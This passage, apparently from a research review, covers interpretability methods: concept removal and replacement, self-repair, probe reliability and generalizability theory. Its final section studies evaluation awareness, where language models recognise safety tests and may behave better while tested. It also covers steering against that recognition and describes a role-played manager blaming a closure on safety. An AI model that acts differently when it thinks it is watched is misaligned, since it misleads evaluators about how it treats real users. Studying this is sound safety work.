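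How much the non-linear remainder matters depends on the layer. After the last layer, a model turns activations into word scores in a nearly linear step, so it can make little use of the remainder. After a removal in an early layer, the model still has many non-linear steps left that could recover the property.

### When later layers rebuild it

Even when a removal succeeds at one layer, the next few layers can restore the information. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from each of BERT's 12 layers in turn and trained new probes on the layers that followed. Those probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual after removals in the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points less accurate after removals in later layers.

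When the word was hidden, by contrast, removing part of speech from the second layer left probes on later layers with an accuracy of only 33% to 42%. A likely reason is that a model that can see the word "table" can work out again that it is usually a noun, while a model that can't see it has to rely on the surrounding words, whose parts of speech have also been removed.

An experimenter who probed only the layer where the property was removed would have missed the recovery. If word prediction had stayed the same, the experimenter would have concluded that BERT doesn't use part of speech, even though BERT had rebuilt it. To prevent this, LEACE includes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which removes the property from each layer in turn. Each extra removal can damage other information, so the random control has to cover the same layers.

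### When other components compensate

The property can also stay absent while the behaviour recovers, as in the Hydra effect. Researchers call this self-repair.

Suppose one attention head gives the correct verb a lead of 2 points over the wrong verb, and a later head adds 1 point, for a total lead of 3. Disabling the earlier head should reduce the lead to 1. But if the later head then adds 2.5 points instead of 1, the lead falls only to 2.5, and the model still chooses the correct verb every time. The manipulation worked, but the choice of verb is too insensitive a measure to detect its effect.

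Recording the lead would show a drop of 0.5 points. To see the full effect, the experimenter can disable the earlier head while holding the later one at its original output of 1 point, which lowers the lead by 2 points. This measures how much the model normally relies on the earlier head, whereas letting the later head respond measures whether the model can work without the earlier one. An experimenter who reports a null result should say which of these was tested.

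Holding other components fixed doesn't reveal simple redundancy. If two heads can each give the correct verb form a large enough lead over the incorrect one, disabling either head leaves the verb correct, even when the other head's output doesn't change. The experimenter has to disable both heads to detect the redundancy.

### Removing the wrong thing

The classifier that guides a removal may rely on something that merely correlates with the property, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022). In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues summarise the concern that most of an intervention's effect may come from damage to correlated properties.

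A toy example shows how this can produce a misleading null. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the subject is singular but the noun just before the verb is plural. Suppose the two nouns have the same number in 90% of sentences. The first coordinate of each activation is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the second coordinate does the same for the nearby noun. The average is then (1, 0.8) for plural subjects and (−1, −0.8) for singular ones, so the direction between the averages mixes the two properties. Removing it has these effects:

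| Subject | Nearby noun | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Plural | (1, 1) | (−0.10, 0.12) |
| Plural | Singular | (1, −1) | (0.88, −1.10) |
| Singular | Plural | (−1, 1) | (−0.88, 1.10) |
| Singular | Singular | (−1, −1) | (0.10, −0.12) |

The removal has nearly erased the grammatical number of both nouns in the common sentences, where the nouns match, but has left it almost untouched in the rare ones, where they differ. Plural and singular subjects now have the same average, so a linear classifier trained on all the sentences in the usual way would not be able to tell them apart.

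Only the rare sentences in which the subject and the nearby noun differ in number can show which of the two a model follows. If the experiment failed to remove the subject's number, a model that follows the subject would continue to do well on these sentences, and the experimenter might conclude that it doesn't use the subject's number.

Ravfogel and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which gender may be undetectable across a whole dataset but still detectable among nurses. They address it by training each of INLP's classifiers on people from a single occupation. Another solution is to balance the sentences so that the two nouns agree half the time. The averages in the toy example would then be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the removal would affect only the subject's number.

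### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues propose two measures of how well an intervention worked, each scored from 0 to 1. Completeness is how far the target property moved towards its intended value, and selectivity is how little the other properties changed.

To check how well a manipulation worked, researchers train validation probes, which estimate the probability of each value of a property from the model's activations. If the manipulation perfectly replaces "singular" with "plural", the probe should give "plural" a probability of 1. If it perfectly removes the information about number, the probe should give each value a probability of 0.5.

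Completeness and selectivity both use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the probe gives 0.7 and 0.3 after a removal, the distance from 0.5 and 0.5 is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. The largest possible distance from 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.6. Selectivity compares the probe's probabilities for another property before and after the removal. If they change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is again 0.2. The largest possible distance from 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.75.

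Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. (This is a different use of the word from the reliability of a test score.) For an intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5, it is

2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.9 / 1.4 ≈ 0.64

An ordinary average would give 0.70. The harmonic mean penalizes an intervention that does well on only one measure. For example, if the probe was certain beforehand, doing nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0, while an ordinary average would give it 0.50.

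The validation probe has to be separate from the probe that guides the intervention. An intervention changes the activations until the guiding probe gives the desired output, but this may happen because of a quirk of that probe, without any change in the property itself. Canby and colleagues therefore trained the two kinds of probe on different sentences and tested the interventions on a third set. They also balanced the validation sentences so that the subject's number was independent of the nearby noun's. Otherwise, the validation probe could have learned to detect the nearby noun's number instead of the subject's, as in the toy example.

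### Removing a value or replacing it

Canby and colleagues applied this framework to BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. On unaltered activations from the last layer, the validation probes identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 99.4% accuracy, and did the same for the nearby noun with 88.4% accuracy, so they could detect both properties when they were present. The table compares four interventions, each at the strength that gave it the highest reliability.

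| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replaces the value, using INLP's classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replaces the value, guided by a neural network probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes a small set of directions chosen to defeat linear classifiers | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

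Replacement was far more complete than removal. INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers, so a failure to find the right directions can't explain the difference between them. INLP removes information by deleting the classifiers' directions from the activation, while AlterRep replaces it by pushing the activation across each classifier's boundary. In the first nine of BERT's 12 layers, the replacement methods guided by neural networks were the most reliable. AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three, and the removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

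Replacing information also lets us test a more specific prediction about behaviour than removing it does. If BERT uses the subject's grammatical number, replacing singular with plural, or the reverse, should make BERT choose the wrong verb. AlterRep caused this error almost every time at most intervention strengths, although BERT normally chose correctly in 98.6% of sentences. Removing the number should only make BERT guess, which general damage to the activations could also do.

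But the low completeness of removal may be partly due to the validation probes. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so the probes were never trained on activations like those a perfect removal would produce. Suppose a removal deletes the property entirely, but the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 for all of these unfamiliar activations. The probe can't distinguish singular from plural, yet the formula gives a completeness of only 0.2.

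Training a new probe on the altered activations, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with gender, would show whether the information is still there. But a retrained probe can adapt to the change, while the rest of the model can't. Canby and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier studies that retrained models after a removal, because those studies show what a model could learn to use, not what it already uses. An experimenter interpreting a null result after a removal should therefore report results from both the original probe and a retrained one. If neither detects the property, the removal probably worked. If only the retrained probe detects it, the information is still there in a form that the model may or may not be able to use.

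### Replacing a value without a probe

The neural network probes that guide some replacements can misrepresent how the model uses a property. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid these probes with Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), which uses the model's own word scores instead. To make the subject of "The key ... on the table" plural, HDMI changes the activation so that the score of "are" rises and that of "is" falls.

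At the last layer, the score of each word is the projection of the activation onto a vector for that word, plus a constant. The most efficient way to raise the score of "are" relative to "is" is therefore to change the activation along the vector for "are" minus the vector for "is". A change chosen only to raise the score of "are" can fail because it may raise the score of "is" by more. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, completeness fell from 0.94 to 0.74 when Khorasani and colleagues left out the part of the change that lowers the original word's score.

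They compared HDMI with three other replacement methods at the last layer, using Canby and colleagues' measures and the same kind of Wikipedia sentences. These are the results for Llama:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| PGD (guided by a probe) | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| FGSM (guided by a probe) | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

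In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, HDMI's reliability was 0.89 and the next best method's was 0.61. But on one set of sentences with a missing subject, HDMI had the lowest reliability of the four methods in Llama, at 0.63, while FGSM reached 0.96.

In several of the grammar tests, all four methods had a perfect selectivity of 1.00, which is probably weak evidence about the methods. They were supposed to leave the kind of preposition near the verb unchanged, but sentences such as "John walked because" contain no preposition. If a property never varies within a test, a probe can give the same output before and after any intervention.

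HDMI's high completeness is also only limited evidence that the method changed the model's representation of the subject's number. The method is designed to make the model prefer "are", so the change of verb can't be evidence that the model uses the subject's number. The validation probe is separate from the intervention, but it reads the activation from which the model is about to produce the verb, so it may detect the upcoming "are" rather than a plural subject. A better test would apply HDMI at the verb, keep the visible verb the same, and check whether a later pronoun becomes "they". Khorasani and colleagues didn't test any removal methods, so their results don't change the comparison between removal and replacement.

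### How much a failed search rules out

Researchers often try removing many components to find the one responsible for a behaviour. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes a search of this kind that failed, and interprets the failure with unusual care.

The study trained small blocks of input vectors that make an otherwise unchanged model carry out an operation, such as shifting a string of digits to the left. Most of the blocks worked well alone. When the researchers put two blocks before the same input, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When the model instead ran twice, applying the second operation to the result of the first, average accuracy was 88.2% to 100%.

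The researchers stopped all later tokens from attending to the second block, to test whether that block was suppressing the first operation. The first operation didn't return in any of 22 combinations of skills and training runs. As a positive control, they blocked access to the first skill's own vectors in a setting where the skill normally worked. Its success rate fell from 100% to 0% every time, which showed that the intervention could remove a block's influence.

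The null result still doesn't rule out the second block as a cause of the failure. The later tokens kept their original positions, so the intervention effectively left an empty gap between the first block and the input. In a separate test, an empty gap of the same length suppressed 63 of 66 trained skills. The intervention therefore removed one possible cause of the failure but introduced another. A positive control like this one shows that a removal takes away what it should, but a sham removal is also needed to show that it adds nothing harmful.

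In another test, the researchers took the coordinates from which a probe could best read a skill's effect and set them to their average values. They changed up to 256 coordinates at once, and the skill's accuracy stayed the same in all 32 cases. As with phrase boundaries in BERT, the model may not have used these coordinates, or it may have had the same information elsewhere. Other components may also have compensated, and the test can't distinguish these explanations.

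One planned test could not have produced a statistically significant result. The researchers wanted to compare removing selected attention heads with removing 100 random sets of heads, on each of nine skills. After correction for nine tests, the smallest possible p-value was 9 / (100 + 1) = 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They noticed the problem before running the study and used 400 random sets, which lowered the minimum to 9 / 401 = 0.022.

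The accuracy measure could detect a recovery. In the three smaller models, copying activations from a context where the first skill still worked raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases. But the best place to intervene varied by case, and no single location, small set of heads or group of layers explained the failures in general.

The study concludes that an unsuccessful search "rules out only the tested interventions". Such a search doesn't show that the cause is spread across many components. A single component could still be responsible if the researchers didn't test it, or if they tested it with an intervention that had side effects.

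## When the probe may be at fault

A probe learns from examples, so its score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the activations. It may score well by learning a shortcut, or badly because it can't read information the model has. Researchers have mostly guarded against misleadingly high scores, but a misleadingly low score makes a successful manipulation look like a failure.

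### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. A probe can do this even if the activations don't represent parts of speech, because it can identify a word such as "table" from them and memorize that "table" is usually a noun.

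A control task measures how much a probe can memorize. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can learn the task only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control task accuracy | Selectivity (points) |
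|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. However, the large network could have memorized most of its answers, although the control task doesn't show that it did.

Selectivity can also change how we interpret a disappointing score. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that received the same word vectors. The large neural network probe was about equally accurate on both, at 97.0% on ELMo and 97.1% on the untrained network, but its selectivity was 8.8 points on ELMo and only 1.6 on the untrained network. Individual words were harder to recognize in ELMo's second layer, so the probe probably relied less on memorized words there and more on what ELMo had learned.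 The similar accuracies therefore don't show that the layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

Later papers disputed how much selectivity reveals. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb, while a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy for the control task is pure memorization. A low control score shows that a probe memorizes poorly, but doesn't show that it reads the activations faithfully. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from a prompt reached 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who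 already has the activations, and reports that this measure doesn't require tuning the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will help a model when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing their position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, so that only position could predict them. Probes with the real labels beat those with shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen.

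### When the score is low

A control task can't explain a low score, but repeating the measurement with a more flexible probe can test whether the original probe was too simple. In one comparison in *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored 0.560 and a small neural network scored 0.525, so the linear probe's simplicity wasn't the reason for its low score. Both probes could still have failed for a shared reason, such as the data.

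Hai and Li (2026) show in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that a probe's performance can depend heavily on the data. They trained linear probes on six language models to tell which of two demographic groups a sentence mentions, in four categories: gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence mentioned a group, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and category. When only 30% of 300 sentences mentioned a group and the rest had random labels, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

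A perfect probe would do only slightly better. Given one sentence from each group, it would rank them correctly if at least one mentioned its group, and would otherwise be right half the time. The chance that neither sentence mentions its group is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the highest possible AUROC is 0.51 + 0.49 / 2 = 0.755. A more flexible probe couldn't exceed this, because sentences that don't mention their group contain no information about it.

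Hai and Li also calculate when a test can detect anything. With 300 sentences, at least 5% to 6% must mention a group, however clearly the model represents it. If fewer do, they recommend reporting that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased. This threshold assumes the best possible probe; on artificial data, trained probes needed two to two and a half times as many informative examples.

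The same reasoning applies to manipulations that work only some of the time. Suppose steering produces a state in 10% of runs and the state never occurs in sham runs. A perfect probe would then separate steered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of only 0.10 + 0.90 / 2 = 0.55. A positive control in which every run contains the state could give an AUROC of 1.00 without revealing this limit.

Making a probe more sensitive shouldn't raise its false-positive rate. Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise and found that treating five re-splits of the same data as independent tests produced false positives 22% to 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

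### A preregistered test with an insensitive probe

Sion searched for traces of the route a model didn't choose. His first null result had no positive control to support it. After two redesigns, he ended the search with a null result that did.

He first checked whether the models could read rules linking places and choose the better of two first moves. A model that can only guess may not represent either route, so a null result from the probe would be weak evidence about how models make choices. Qwen3-4B was right on 9 of 16 problems (56%), below the pass mark of 70%. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B also failed, at 61% and 55%. Gemma-4-31B-it solved all 40 screening problems, then 60 of 60 short problems and 48 of 60 longer ones from a new set.

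Sion also checked the decoding target before recording any activations. He had planned to decode the last place on the unchosen route, but the prompt gave that place the smallest reward in all 300 pilot problems, so a decoder could have found it by comparing rewards. He switched to the second place on the route.

The probe compared the activation just before the model's answer with the model's input vector for each of six place names. These vectors don't depend on the rest of the prompt. Sion trained the probe on separate problems, fixed its settings and the criteria for success, and opened the test data once. A pair of related problems counted as a success only if the probe was right on both, which independent guesses would achieve for 1 pair in 36 (2.8%).

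The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, succeeded on 19.5%. Sion had required the probe to beat four baselines, but it beat only one.

This null result is evidence that the probe, as built, found the unchosen place less often than a simple reader of the text did. We can infer almost nothing about Gemma from it, because Sion hadn't shown that the probe could read any place name. Another probe of the same design identified the first place on the chosen route only 18.8% of the time, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing, even though the prompt states that place explicitly.

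Sion then used the development data to look for the fault, since he could no longer use the test data. Simple linear probes identified the model's choice from its activations with 97% to 100% accuracy, so the recordings were sound. The weak point was the place names, which were arbitrary labels. Their input vectors apparently differed too much from Gemma's representations of them after it had read the problem. When Sion replaced those vectors with the activations recorded as the model read each name in the prompt, accuracy for the first place on the chosen route rose to about 96%.

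The new probe also seemed to identify the second place on the unchosen route, but choosing by elimination worked even better in this version of the task. Sion had already written a protocol for a new confirmatory test, but he cancelled it because more data couldn't have shown whether the probe was detecting the unchosen route or ruling out the chosen one.

### The repaired design

In the new problems, the unchosen route split into two branches, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Each problem had a partner in which the branches swapped roles, but the correct first move and the chosen route stayed the same. Sion had to lengthen the dead ends because the answer could be found by counting how often each name appeared in the prompt.

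He also controlled what a decoder could learn from the name vectors. In the main condition, the rules that differed between partners came after the prompt had introduced both candidate names, so the activations for those names were bit-for-bit identical in the two problems. A decoder that used only these activations and the model's choice would give the same answer both times and be right exactly half the time. Any accuracy above that had to come from the activation just before the model's answer.

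Sion also had to change the scoring rule. The plan had been to count pairs in which both answers were right and compare the result with 25%, the rate for two independent guesses. But a decoder that always gives opposite answers to the two problems in a pair, assigning them at random, gets both right half the time and both wrong half the time. It scores 50% with no information, and in a simulation it counted as successful every time under the planned rule. Before recording the new activations, Sion switched to accuracy on single problems, where chance is 50%.

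The new design also had two positive controls. The easier one was to name the first place on the chosen route. The probe failed this control at first, then passed it after Sion enlarged the dataset and changed the layer. The harder one was to identify which branch of the chosen route led to the reward, and the probe was right 75.6% of the time.

The harder control is more informative because it uses the same kind of question as the main test. However, in some of its problems the name vectors differed between partners, and those differences may have helped the probe. The vectors were identical for the chosen route in only 26 groups of related problems. The probe was right 71.2% of the time on those groups (95% interval 59.6% to 82.7%), but Sion selected this subset after the planned analyses.

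On the unchosen route, the probe was right 52.1% of the time (p = 0.18). This null result shows only that a probe able to answer a similar question about Gemma's chosen route found no clear trace of the answer for the unchosen one. The result also depends on the order of the prompt. When the differing rules came before the candidate names, accuracy on the unchosen route was 70.3%. The name vectors alone gave 44.5%, so the probe seems to have needed them together with the activation before the answer. An experimenter who reported only the first ordering could have concluded that Gemma keeps no readable information about routes it rejects.

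### Why controls should come before the test

Sion's original test used up a sealed set of 4,800 problems to evaluate a probe that couldn't read names printed in the prompt. The probe had already done worse than the text baseline on the development data, succeeding on 3.0% of pairs compared with 15.6%. Sion ran the test anyway because he had fixed the protocol, and changing the probe in response to poor results would have undermined the preregistration. A preregistration can avoid this problem by specifying that the test will run only if the probe first passes a control.

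Running the controls first also prevents a bias. An experimenter who sees the main result before checking the probe has a strong reason to look for faults after a null result and little reason after a success. If they repair the probe after each null and stop at the first positive result, they will eventually find an effect that isn't there. In the repaired design, Sion set the pass marks before he saw the scores, so he had already decided how to treat a null if a control failed.

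### One concept and 36 prompts

Another possible fault of a probe built by subtraction is that its direction depends on the texts the experimenter chose to compare. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this dependence for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Researchers usually record activations for prompts that announce a test and for prompts that describe ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They score the direction by how well it separates new examples of the two kinds. Noël's score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether this score rises or falls with model size.

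Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed them around identical task texts. The table shows four Qwen2.5 models' scores for three of these pairs. All three use the same test description, in which human supervisors monitor the session.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
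| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to choose the first description would report that awareness grows with size, and one who chose the third would report that it shrinks. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

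A correlation based on four models can easily change sign by chance. Noël calculates that 83% of the time, noise alone would have produced both signs under every description of a test. He therefore split the scoring examples into halves and estimated the relationship with model size separately in each. Across the 36 pairs of prompts, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller samples. Each pair therefore produces a fairly stable trend across these four models, but might produce a different one across four others.

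The directions also differed between prompt pairs. Two directions built from the same pair of prompts but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37. The direction therefore depends on the contrast with ordinary use as well as on the description of the test. Similarly, the choice of control sentences changed how closely pain resembled fear in Tagliabue and colleagues' work.

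### Generalizability theory

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed in 1972 for measurements that depend on the measurer's choices. A typical use is essay grading, as in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025). The aim is to compare students, but their scores also depend on the essay topics and graders, which are samples from the many that the examiners could have used.

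The theory divides the variation in scores among these sources and their combinations. A grader who is stricter with everyone doesn't change the ranking of students, but if two graders disagree about which students are better, the ranking depends on who did the grading. Assigning more essays won't fix this if the same grader marks all of them, because that grader's preferences affect every essay. Adding graders helps because their different preferences partly cancel out.

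In Noël's study, the models take the place of the students, the pairs of prompts the graders, and the individual texts, or items, the essays. The generalizability coefficient estimates how reliably a design ranks the models, from 0 to 1:

M / (M + P/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance due to real differences between models. P is the variance from models responding differently to different prompts, and I is the variance from models responding differently to different items. R is the remaining variance that affects the ranking, k is the number of prompt pairs, and n is the number of item samples.

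If M = 1, P = 9, I = 1 and R = 0, the coefficient with one prompt pair and one item sample is 1 / (1 + 9 + 1) = 0.09. With one prompt pair and 100 item samples, it is 1 / (1 + 9 + 0.01) = 0.10, because the 9 doesn't change. With 100 prompt pairs and one item sample, it is 1 / (1 + 0.09 + 1) = 0.48.

Noël's results follow this pattern. Differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores, and P was 13.4 times as large as I. The coefficient was 0.018 for the usual design, which uses one prompt pair. It would rise to 0.021 with unlimited items and to 0.541 with unlimited prompts. He repeated the analysis on two more families of models.

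| Models | Number of sizes | Correlations with size | Positive correlations | Variance due to the model | P / I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 7.7 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 2.1 |

The 0.8% figure is therefore not typical of all models, and it comes from only four. It could also be low because those four models hardly differ in evaluation awareness. When Noël averaged each model's scores over all 36 pairs, the highest and lowest averages differed by only 0.023. A small share for the model shows that the scores can't rank these models reliably, but it doesn't show that the probe fails to detect awareness in each of them.

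Noël may also have increased the effect of the prompts by writing unusually varied ones. He replies that the correlations in both earlier studies fall within the range his prompts produced, but this is weak support because that range covers almost every possible correlation. The finding that each study could reasonably have used a different prompt doesn't depend on this reply.

He estimates that a reliable ranking would need about nine prompt pairs if models differ as much as published scores suggest. Using OLMo-2's own data, he estimates ten. With the smaller differences he measured in Qwen2.5, adding prompts alone would never reach the conventional standard of 0.80, so he would also have to add items.

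Other measures of language models have similar problems. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared the safety scores of five models. Models ranking differently on different benchmarks accounted for 58.8% of the variance, and the coefficient was 0.251. With so few models, its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) applies the theory to models' preferences, using a ratio that approaches 1 when a result describes a particular pairing of model and instrument. But *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports that the choice among three prompting strategies contributed little of the variance in its measurements.

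### Directions without content

Averaging over prompts makes a score more repeatable, but the score may still measure the wrong thing. In Noël's scoring set, the examples of tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, and the examples of ordinary use were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. A direction could therefore score well by responding to the format.

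Noël adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task to find out how well a meaningless direction would score. One of the earlier studies had built its direction from pairs of texts, subtracting one text's activations from the other's. Noël chose at random which text to subtract in each pair, so the resulting directions no longer distinguished tests from ordinary use. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one prompt format and 0.203 with another.

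The right baseline for such a score is therefore the score of a meaningless direction, not zero. Even against this baseline, the result depended on the format. Three of the four models scored clearly above their meaningless directions under one of the two formats, but none did so under both, and the published code doesn't show which format the researchers used.

### What this means for a manipulation check

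Most manipulation checks compare the same model with and without the manipulation. If a prompt gives one model higher scores than another, it affects both conditions equally and cancels out. Noël's 0.8% therefore doesn't mean that a single-prompt probe can't detect a manipulation. He didn't test whether the measured effect of a manipulation depends on the probe's prompts, which is what matters for a check.

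The low similarity between his directions suggests that a probe could miss a real change. Suppose a manipulation shifts the activations by 0.5 standard deviations along the direction from one pair of prompts, but the experimenter measures them along the direction from another pair. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.37 and equal noise, the measured shift is about 0.19 standard deviations. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 450 runs per group, compared with 63 for the full shift. An experimenter who stopped at 63 would probably detect no change and might conclude that the manipulation had failed.

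The directions still overlap, however, so steering with one and measuring with another makes a check less circular but not independent.

A better check would pair each of several descriptions of the state with several descriptions of its absence, build a direction from each pair, and report every result. Each direction would need its own positive control and a comparison with meaningless directions. If all of them passed their controls and none showed an effect, a failed manipulation would be a much better explanation than it is after a single null result. If only some responded, the wording of their prompts would suggest what had changed. For example, if only the directions built from prompts about human supervisors responded, the manipulation would have changed how the model represents being watched, but perhaps not whether it recognizes a test. That difference matters to researchers who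 steer models against evaluation awareness.

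## Does a model that stops mentioning a test stop recognising it?

Developers use safety tests to predict how a model will treat real users, but the prediction can fail if the model recognises the tests and behaves better during them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

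Some researchers therefore steer a model away from its representation of being tested and repeat the safety tests. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the tests. If it behaves just as well, either it behaves well whether or not it recognises the tests, or it still recognises them. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025), an early study of this kind, found that steering changed safety behaviour significantly, but differently in different models.

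### Recognition, mentions and behaviour

These experiments involve the model's internal representation of being in a test, what it says about being in one, and how it behaves. The usual manipulation check counts how often the model mentions a test. If that count falls, the model may be recognising fewer tests, or it may be mentioning fewer of the tests it recognises. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and says so in 80% of those cases, so that it mentions a test 72% of the time. Steering that halves either rate lowers mentions to 36%, but if it halves only the rate of mentioning, the model still recognises 90% of the tests.

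A mention that survives the steering is more informative, because it shows that the model still suspected a test in that run.

Whether steering stops a model recognising a test or only stops it mentioning the test matters most when behaviour doesn't change. Suppose we initially think a model is equally likely to be one that always behaves well or one that behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves whenever it doesn't. If the steering has a 30% chance of removing recognition, unchanged good behaviour raises the probability that the model always behaves well from 0.50 to 1 / (1 + 0.70), or 0.59. If the chance is 90%, the probability rises to 0.91.

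### How closely mentions follow a probe

Heidari and colleagues compared how six open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters represented being tested internally with whether they mentioned it. They built their probe from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At its best layer in each model, the probe separated questions from MASK, a test of honesty, from real user requests with an AUROC above 0.7.

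This is only modest evidence that the models recognize tests. The questions and requests also differ in topic, style and length, and Noël's meaningless directions showed how well a probe can score on such differences. In Nemotron3-49B, when the researchers averaged the probe's reading over the whole prompt, a threshold set on two other benchmarks misclassified MASK questions. The probe was evidently responding to something other than whether the prompt was a test.

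To measure mentions, the researchers had GPT-5.4 score 3,000 responses per model from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its answer because it thinks it is being tested). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The probe's correlation with these scores stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models its highest correlation was below that of random directions.

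The correlations could not have been high, because the models so rarely mentioned a test. If a share p of responses contains a mention, the rank correlation is approximately

√3 × √(p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUROC − 1)

where the AUROC is for telling responses with a mention from those without. In Qwen3-32B, 5.3% of responses scored above 0, so even a perfect probe would reach a correlation of only 0.39. In Nemotron3-49B, where 0.17% did, the limit is 0.07. Qwen3-32B's highest correlation, 0.188, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, which sounds much better than "below 0.19".

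The best of ten sets of random directions in the same model reached a correlation of 0.134, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.67. This is a demanding baseline, since there was only one probe.

All the prompts in this comparison were tests. If a model recognized them all equally well, differences in recognition couldn't explain why it mentioned the test in some and not others. The low correlations show only that, for a single prompt, a researcher can't use this probe to predict whether the model will mention the test, or use a mention to infer the probe's reading. Mentions may still be related to recognition.

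### Judges that disagree

The number of mentions also depends on what the judge counts. Heidari and colleagues rescored the same responses with a looser instruction, asking GPT-5.4 for a number from 0 to 100 without defining the values in between. About 3% of the Qwen models' responses scored above 0. For the Olmo models trained as assistants, 57% to 67% did, compared with 3% to 6% under the stricter instruction.

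The researchers read 80 responses that the strict judge had scored 0 and the loose judge at least 75. Only four referred explicitly to an evaluation. Most of the others discussed the role the prompt had assigned. The loose judge gave a 95 to one response in which a model playing a supermarket manager worked out how to blame a closure on safety in the area instead of on money, as its boss had instructed.

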